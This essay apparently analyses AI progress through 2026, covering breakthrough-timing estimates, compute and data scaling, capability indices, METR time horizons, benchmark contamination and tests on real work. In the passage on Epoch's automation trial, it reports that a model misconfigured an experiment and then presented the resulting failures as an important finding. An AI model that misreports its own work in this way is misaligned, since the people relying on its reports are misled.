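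P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t)

The probability is one half when t = a, so the median wait equals the idea's age. It is three quarters when t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance that the next advance comes within a third of that age. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median of nine years and a lower quartile of three. Alexander makes the same calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. His list of landmarks also includes the reasoning models of 2024, and the formula works for them too:

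| Size of the missing advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

Alexander argues that someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough as big as the transformer should still give a 25% chance to finding it within three years, which is about as long as many believers in scaling expect AGI to take. The table also shows that the expected wait depends heavily on how big a breakthrough one thinks is needed. Khoja and Hiscott think lasting memory needs only an advance on the scale of reasoning models, and if they are right, the median wait is two years.

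The formula's only information about AI is the dates of past landmarks, so its answer depends on which landmarks are listed. Alexander's list jumps from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1976 would have got a median wait of nine years, but the real wait was 34. The formula gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this example doesn't refute it, but it does show how wide the range of likely waits is. Adding the LSTM, published in 1997, or the popularisation of backpropagation in the 1980s would shrink the gap. Recent advances probably look more numerous because people remember them better.

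The estimate is also for the next advance of a given size, which may not be the one AGI needs. A new architecture that made models ten times cheaper would count as an advance the size of the transformer, but might still leave them unable to learn on the job. AGI may also need more than one advance. If it needs two the size of the transformer, and researchers look for both at once in independent searches, the chance of having both within t years is (t/(9 + t))². The time needed for a 25% chance then rises from three years to nine, and the median from nine years to almost 22.

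Alexander considers whether the easy ideas are already gone, and answers that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has grown faster than almost any other field, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than this rule predicts. But Sutskever says that in the last few years scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and that there are now more companies than ideas. Alexander himself says laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If both are right, counting researchers exaggerates how many people are looking for the missing idea.

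Researchers then have to turn the idea into a working system. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the delay would be much shorter next time, because most of it went on building up computing power that the laboratories now have. The early experiments may not need much computing power either. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at increasingly large scales. He said SSI might have 50 promising ideas and no way to tell which was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough computing power to find out, partly because its larger rivals use so much of theirs to serve customers.

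Alexander also says that the missing idea may cause hardly any delay. He thinks that if scaling stopped working, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume where it left off. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it assumes that the right proposal already exists, and Lindy's law gives no reason to think so. His own formula gives only about a 10% chance of an advance the size of the transformer in any given year.

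### Whether LLMs could find it themselves

These breakthroughs could come sooner if AI systems help search for them. Altman suggested at TreeHacks that models were finally smart enough to help find the next architecture.

The laboratories' own figures suggest that models already do a good deal of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and people still direct the work and set the research priorities. A person had to step in on more than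 half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

Neither figure is good evidence of whether models can produce new ideas. Much research consists of writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed, so a model could lead a quarter of it without ever proposing anything as original as the transformer.

Kirgis and colleagues tried to test this independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the failures fit Altman's remark about long tasks that take judgement, since choosing a line of research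 is one such task.

Agents that are only good at engineering could still shorten the wait for a breakthrough. Suppose building and running experiments takes up four fifths of the time needed to find and prove a new idea, and agents make that part ten times faster. The whole search would then take 28% as long, cutting a nine-year wait to about two and a half years. If experiments take up only half the time, the wait would fall to about five years. Even an unlimited number of agents couldn't reduce it below four and a half, because people would still do the other half of the work at their usual speed. Experiments also need computing power, so the supply of chips would limit how many the agents could run at once.

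## Do more compute and data still buy more capability?

While Sutskever and others look for new ideas, the biggest labs keep buying chips. Labs can use the chips for pretraining, for reinforcement learning or to generate longer answers, and the returns on each use have changed over time.

### Why pretraining seemed to stall

In November 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts. The following month, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet.

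SemiAnalysis disputed the reports. It claimed that Anthropic had finished a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed as well as expected for its size. It said Anthropic kept the model back and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would have made commercial sense, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis was right, the absence of big new releases didn't show that big models had failed.

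OpenAI did release its large model, as GPT-4.5, in February 2025. It had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters of chips, according to its chief system architect, whom *GPT 4.5* quotes. A million output tokens cost $150, ten times the price of GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

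People may have expected too much of GPT-4.5. GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, so GPT-4.5's tenfold increase was only half as large a step on a logarithmic scale. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with compute. Meta had released them within eight months, so they differed mainly in size and compute, not in method. GPT-4.5 scored as well as the trend predicted, or better. The test is rough because it applies a trend from one company's models to another's. Still, it suggests that pretraining was improving models, but no longer by enough to justify the cost.

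Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) shows how bad the bargain was. Developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new reasoning methods let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance:

old method: $200 million pretraining + $2 million post-training = $202 million

new method: $20 million pretraining + $2 million post-training = $22 million

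These are illustrative figures from limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks. Still, they explain why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

To continue the earlier trend in training compute, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. The researcher You estimated that this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. He and his colleagues therefore expected a pause in the trend, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

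### Larger models return

In March 2026, OpenAI finished pretraining a model called Spud and decided to shut down its video app Sora, partly to free up computing power for Spud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI released Spud in April as GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that the model matched GPT-5.4's speed per token. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Big Technology that Spud was "a new pre-train" and said it contained "maybe two years' worth of research", R&D World reported.

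Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the same month but did not release it generally, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in its system card. Anthropic charged its partners five times the per-token price of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests a much larger model, though the price may also reflect a shortage of chips.

Neither company disclosed the size of its model or the compute it had used. Then in November OpenAI published something more useful. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of company code that the models hadn't trained on. Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent figures for Claude. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*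 (2026) reports both sets. It also gives scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three rows show how much capability a developer can add without improving the pretrained model. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but worse at almost everything people wanted to use it for. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss had changed little by GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The late-2024 reports of a plateau were therefore broadly right about what OpenAI was releasing. Zvi adds that the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. That was before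 Spud, so OpenAI must have found some way to improve its pretrained models without starting from scratch. Spud only reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

The loss then fell much further. Claude's loss also fell, from 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies test on different data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) said OpenAI's curve confirmed what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention.

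I think he is right that pretrained models have improved, but that doesn't show that more compute was the reason. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute and lowered the loss by about 0.034. Going from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra lowered it by 0.115, which at the same rate would take more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, far more than OpenAI has. Unless something is wrong with the measurements, much of the fall must come from better methods or better data. Since the test consists of code, training on a higher proportion of code could also lower the loss. OpenAI credits the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

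Measurement problems are also possible. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a total loss of 91, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 95 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.96 per token. Such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have hidden some real progress and made the later fall look more sudden. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Zvi doubts it.

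Outsiders have no reliable estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. One speculative estimate put Anthropic's Mythos at around 10^27. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26, and often much less. If both figures are right, Mythos is an exception.

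Without these numbers, outsiders can't work out how much capability an extra unit of compute added in 2026, or whether it added less than in 2023. They also can't check Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6. Raschka says he would love to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training compute, which would help settle this question.

The loss figures also don't correspond closely to capability. According to 机器之心, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but Epoch AI's index had not accelerated comparably. However, Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year, and that they began to produce groundbreaking results after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

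### Data

Sutskever's claim of "peak data" had support from a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. An earlier version of their study had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

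At 6 operations per parameter per token, a run of a given size needs this many tokens:

tokens = √(operations × tokens per parameter ÷ 6)

| Training operations | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion | 408 trillion |

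The first column uses the Chinchilla ratio, and the second describes a smaller, cheaper model with more training. Both assume a standard network that uses all its parameters for every token, which many current models don't. Even in the second column, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations would need less than a seventh of the central estimate of available human text, so the quantity of text probably isn't what limits it. A run of 10^28 operations would come close to the limit or pass it.

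High-quality text may run out before text overall does. Ord imagines a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it wouldn't become more useful. He thinks something similar happened after GPT-4, because developers had already used most of the best books and had mainly Reddit comments left to add.

Synthetic data has changed the problem since then. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of the number needed to train a model of the same size on that token. A lab with spare compute can therefore produce as much text as it likes, and in mathematics or programming it can discard answers that fail a check. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on synthetic data along with web text and private datasets, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card.

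It is much less clear that this works for subjects where no program can check whether an answer is good. The Information's sources complained in 2024 that synthetic data was making new models resemble the older ones that generated it. No leading laboratory has said what share of its training data is now synthetic, or how a model would have turned out without synthetic data. Human text could still run out, as forecast, but scaling would no longer have to stop when it does.

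Synthetic data also makes the compute figures harder to interpret. If a huge model writes the training text for a small one, the small model's final run may use little compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used for the huge model. Epoch AI itself raises this problem, which is a reason to treat Anthropic's figure of 10^26 with caution.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly badly. He started from OpenAI's two charts for o1, which show its scores on a mathematics contest called AIME as the compute for reinforcement learning or for answering grows by a factor of about 100:

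inference: from 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase

reinforcement learning: from 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase

The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for inference compute. Ten times the reinforcement learning compute therefore raises the score about as much as √10, or about three, times the inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and o3, supports this, because the score rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points for each.

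Ord explains that reinforcement learning was a good deal anyway, because developers had started with so little of it. If pretraining costs 1 unit, the total changes like this:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row adds roughly the same improvement. The first tenfold increase barely affects the total cost, but the last multiplies it by more than five. An xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Since he also thought pretraining had stalled, he concluded that longer answers were the main remaining way to turn compute into better results. Developers have to pay for the longer answers every time someone asks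 a question.

Ord's estimate rests on very few charts, nearly all about one mathematics contest. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and xAI's chart had no numbers either. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other tests, which fits his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But OpenAI hasn't said it did, so this isn't an independent check.

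A contest score also doesn't measure everything reinforcement learning improves. Training on a hundred new kinds of task may add few points on AIME but make a model much more useful. The amount of compute needed to raise the score may also depend on the training method. Khatri and colleagues compared several methods in 2025, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time, and found that some levelled off at higher scores than others. A better method could give Ord's curve a different slope or a higher ceiling.

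Even the expensive option in the last row of the table can make sense for a company with many users. Suppose the company spends 1 unit on training and 10 units a year on answering questions. Scaled to that training budget, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from the level in the third row would add a one-time 4.5 units. Tripling inference compute instead would add 20 units every year, so the extra training would pay for itself within three months.

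Nobody has been able to test Ord's ratio properly on the models of 2026, because the laboratories don't publish how much reinforcement learning they use. His view of the costs fits what happened next, since OpenAI returned to pretraining a few months after he said cheap reinforcement learning was nearly finished. Epoch AI had predicted this for much the same reason. His broader conclusion has held up less well, because pretrained models improved a great deal in 2026 and OpenAI gives compute part of the credit. Ord could answer that Anthropic's success with fairly small runs shows that progress comes from better methods rather than scale, and the published figures don't rule that out.

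Inference compute, meanwhile, is becoming more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that took o1 from 20% to 80% would take three years if the number of questions stayed the same, but that number will change.

### What the next hundredfold would cost

Kilcher said that scaling could continue for another two or three orders of magnitude but wouldn't be worth the money. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would grow a hundredfold in 2.9 years and a thousandfold in 4.3, or by mid-2028 and late 2029 if counted from GPT-5's release.

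Developers probably can't keep up that pace. About a third of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, growth slows to 2.9-fold a year, and the same increases take 4.3 and 6.4 years.

The most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at around $500 million. A run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would cost $50 billion at the same prices, or about $23 billion if chips became 30% more cost-effective each year for three years. This is conceivable, since OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A run a thousand times larger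 would cost about $160 billion, even after more than four years of cheaper chips. That is about a fifth of the $750 billion in long-term compute commitments that Parekh's *AI* (2026) attributes to OpenAI.

OpenAI's power plans support the same conclusion. According to a company memo described in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and expects about 30 by 2030, which is roughly 16 times as much. If chips also deliver a third more computing per watt each year, as OpenAI's recent growth implies, the company's total computing power would rise about 65-fold. Even if the plan succeeds, that falls short of Kilcher's second order of magnitude unless OpenAI devotes a larger share of its chips to a single training run.

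OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their compute faster than the chip industry has expanded, by taking a bigger share of its output. Epoch AI expects that share to stop rising within a few years. After that, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require world spending on AI chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, since companies would still get better chips and could keep training new models on the ones they had.

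But the size of the largest training run may be the wrong thing to measure. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run. They attributed about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms. At that rate, three years of better algorithms are worth as much as a 27-fold increase in compute. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

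## Did progress slow after GPT-5?

The loss figures show that pretrained models got better at predicting text in 2026. But Kilcher's complaint in August 2025 was about what new models could do. He and Newport both expected the gains to shrink, and enough models have now been released to check that prediction.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole period well, because GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for GPT-6 Astra, and every leading model would now get nearly full marks on a test that suited GPT-4. Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale using a method it developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI, a model needs scores on at least four of the benchmarks to get a rating.

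The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program finds the model ratings, benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model rated 150 should score 50%, one rated 160 should score 88%, and one rated 170 should score 98%. Someone who saw only these scores would think progress had nearly stopped after 160, but a harder test would still show a clear gap between the last two models.

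Only differences between ratings mean anything, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the models that held the record, from a table by Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
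| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167 in September 2026, which raised the rate since GPT-5 to about 15.8 points a year.

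The comparison depends a little on the starting point. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes the jump that came with the first reasoning models and makes the rate before GPT-5 17.7 points a year, so progress may have slowed slightly afterwards. But Epoch AI's score for a given model can change between editions. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 169 in October, level with Claude Opus 5.5. With the October score, the rate after GPT-5 is also 17.7 points a year.

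Progress was much slower before reasoning models. The top score on the index rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the index grew about 90% faster afterwards. On this index, the turn to reasoning and reinforcement learning coincided with faster progress, which fits poorly with Newport's history, in which pretraining produced the large improvements and the later ones were minor.

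Kilcher had some reason to be disappointed, because he was speaking during a lull. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, the record rose by 3.2 points, or about 7 a year, half the usual rate. The lull could be partly noise, because the intervals are wide, and it ended with Gemini 3 Pro in November.

His comparison with phones also describes the individual releases fairly well, since each was a small upgrade, but the upgrades came much more often than before. OpenAI released four record-setting models between December 2025 and April 2026. Each added between 1 and 5 points to the company's previous best, and together they added 11. GPT-4o had improved on the original GPT-4 by less than 3 points in 14 months.

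The newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, continue the pattern. Both came out in November and moved to the top of the index. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of long coding projects, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor by 5.2 points on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. The developers chose which figures to present, but outsiders had measured similar gains. On its own index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only two months older.

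### METR's time horizons

METR's measure is easier to interpret than the ECI because it expresses a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in ten minutes.

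METR first times human experts on its tasks, which mostly involve software. It then runs the model on each task about eight times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which come from the same curve.

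METR first published these estimates for the models since GPT-5:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 5 min – 4 h 25 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min – 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min – 20 h 25 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h 35 min | 3 h 20 min – 17 h 30 min |
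| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 14 h 30 min | 6 h – 98 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | – |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, which raised its estimates to 3 h 34 min for GPT-5 and 5 h 20 min for Opus 4.5. In March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and brought the figure for Opus 4.6 down to about 12 hours.

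On the newer tasks, the horizon grew roughly 3.4-fold in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, a rate that would have taken it from GPT-5's level to only about six and a half hours. Poleg reports that METR later fitted a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Opus 4.6 alone is weak evidence of faster growth, because the lower end of its interval is close to what the old trend predicts. The combined series shows no sign of a slowdown after GPT-5 and probably points to faster growth.

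This measure could have missed a slowdown or an acceleration since the spring of 2026, because METR has too few very long tasks to find the task length at which the strongest models fail half the time. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and in June it warned that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust.

### Half the time is not very often

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so someone who needed it to succeed four times out of five could rely on it only for tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

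Some gap between the two horizons is inevitable. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple model of it, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

This is LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, with minutes in place of tokens. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so an agent with a constant failure rate has an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but the actual ratio between the two horizons was 0.09, not 0.32.

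| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 min | 94% | 80% |
| 1 h 33 min | 80% | 66% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 20 h | 6% | 30% |

Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and less often on long ones. (METR had few tasks near 20 hours, so the last row is mostly extrapolation.) The most likely explanation is that tasks differ in more than length. Some half-hour jobs contain a step the model always fails, while some day-long jobs consist of many steps it does reliably. If so, errors don't simply accumulate with time, although LeCun's argument requires that they do. But users also can't tell from a task's length whether the model will complete it.

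GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released days before Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore well ahead at 50% reliability but slightly behind at 80%. Reliability has improved since then. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months, much the same as the 50% horizon. If the gap for Opus 4.5 is typical, the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by more than a year at that rate.

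### Whether the benchmark gains are real

All these measures would be misleading if models scored well because they had already seen the answers. The best-documented case of this is SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding ability. It has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see.

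OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a detail of the original fix, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem correctly but couldn't guess these unstated requirements would score about 84%.

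The audit also found contamination, as the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. In one problem from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI has since also found flawed problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

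Bad tests lower the scores of models that haven't memorized the answers, which makes late progress look slower than it is. Contamination raises the scores of models that have memorized them, but it wouldn't necessarily create a false trend. If every generation of models had seen the same share of the answers, all their scores would be too high, but the yearly gain would be about right. Contamination could hide a slowdown only if it got worse with each generation. That could happen, since developers train models on newer data and on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

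The problem goes beyond coding. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It passed one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Artificial Analysis responded to such worries by keeping 60% of the tests in its index private, and Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon still came first (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*). Developers can't train on hidden questions, but they can still train on similar ones.

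A better check comes from Epoch AI, which had models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game, by looking at the screen and clicking. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Because the game is almost ten years old and the internet is full of advice on it, the researchers also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, against 17% at the original's. This shows that Astra wasn't merely reciting strategy guides, but not that it plays the new game better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top players win about 95% of games in the sequel.

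Some of the benchmark gains are therefore inflated, but inflation would have to account for nearly all of the 15 points a year for progress to have plateaued.

### What people get done with the models

Benchmarks also leave out most of what makes a job hard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model got one attempt, with roughly the information a new employee would have. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Every piece of work from the six models either needed revision or was unacceptable.

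The mistakes were often failures of judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had been shown many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. The researchers dropped one task because it had become too easy, and Epoch AI now uses Fable for part of that work. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November, and the two newest models didn't meet the standard either.

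Epoch AI is one small research group, and it judged the work itself. A broader test, the Remote Labor Index, used real freelance projects in fields such as product design and game development. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). That result is too old to describe current models, but it shows that benchmark scores at the time were a poor guide to whether AI could complete real projects, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

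Researchers have studied programmers' output more than that of any other group. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. The developers who came back took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR suspected that the true benefit was larger, because many developers wouldn't submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. This weak evidence suggests that the tools went from slowing developers down to speeding them up at about the time critics were announcing a plateau.

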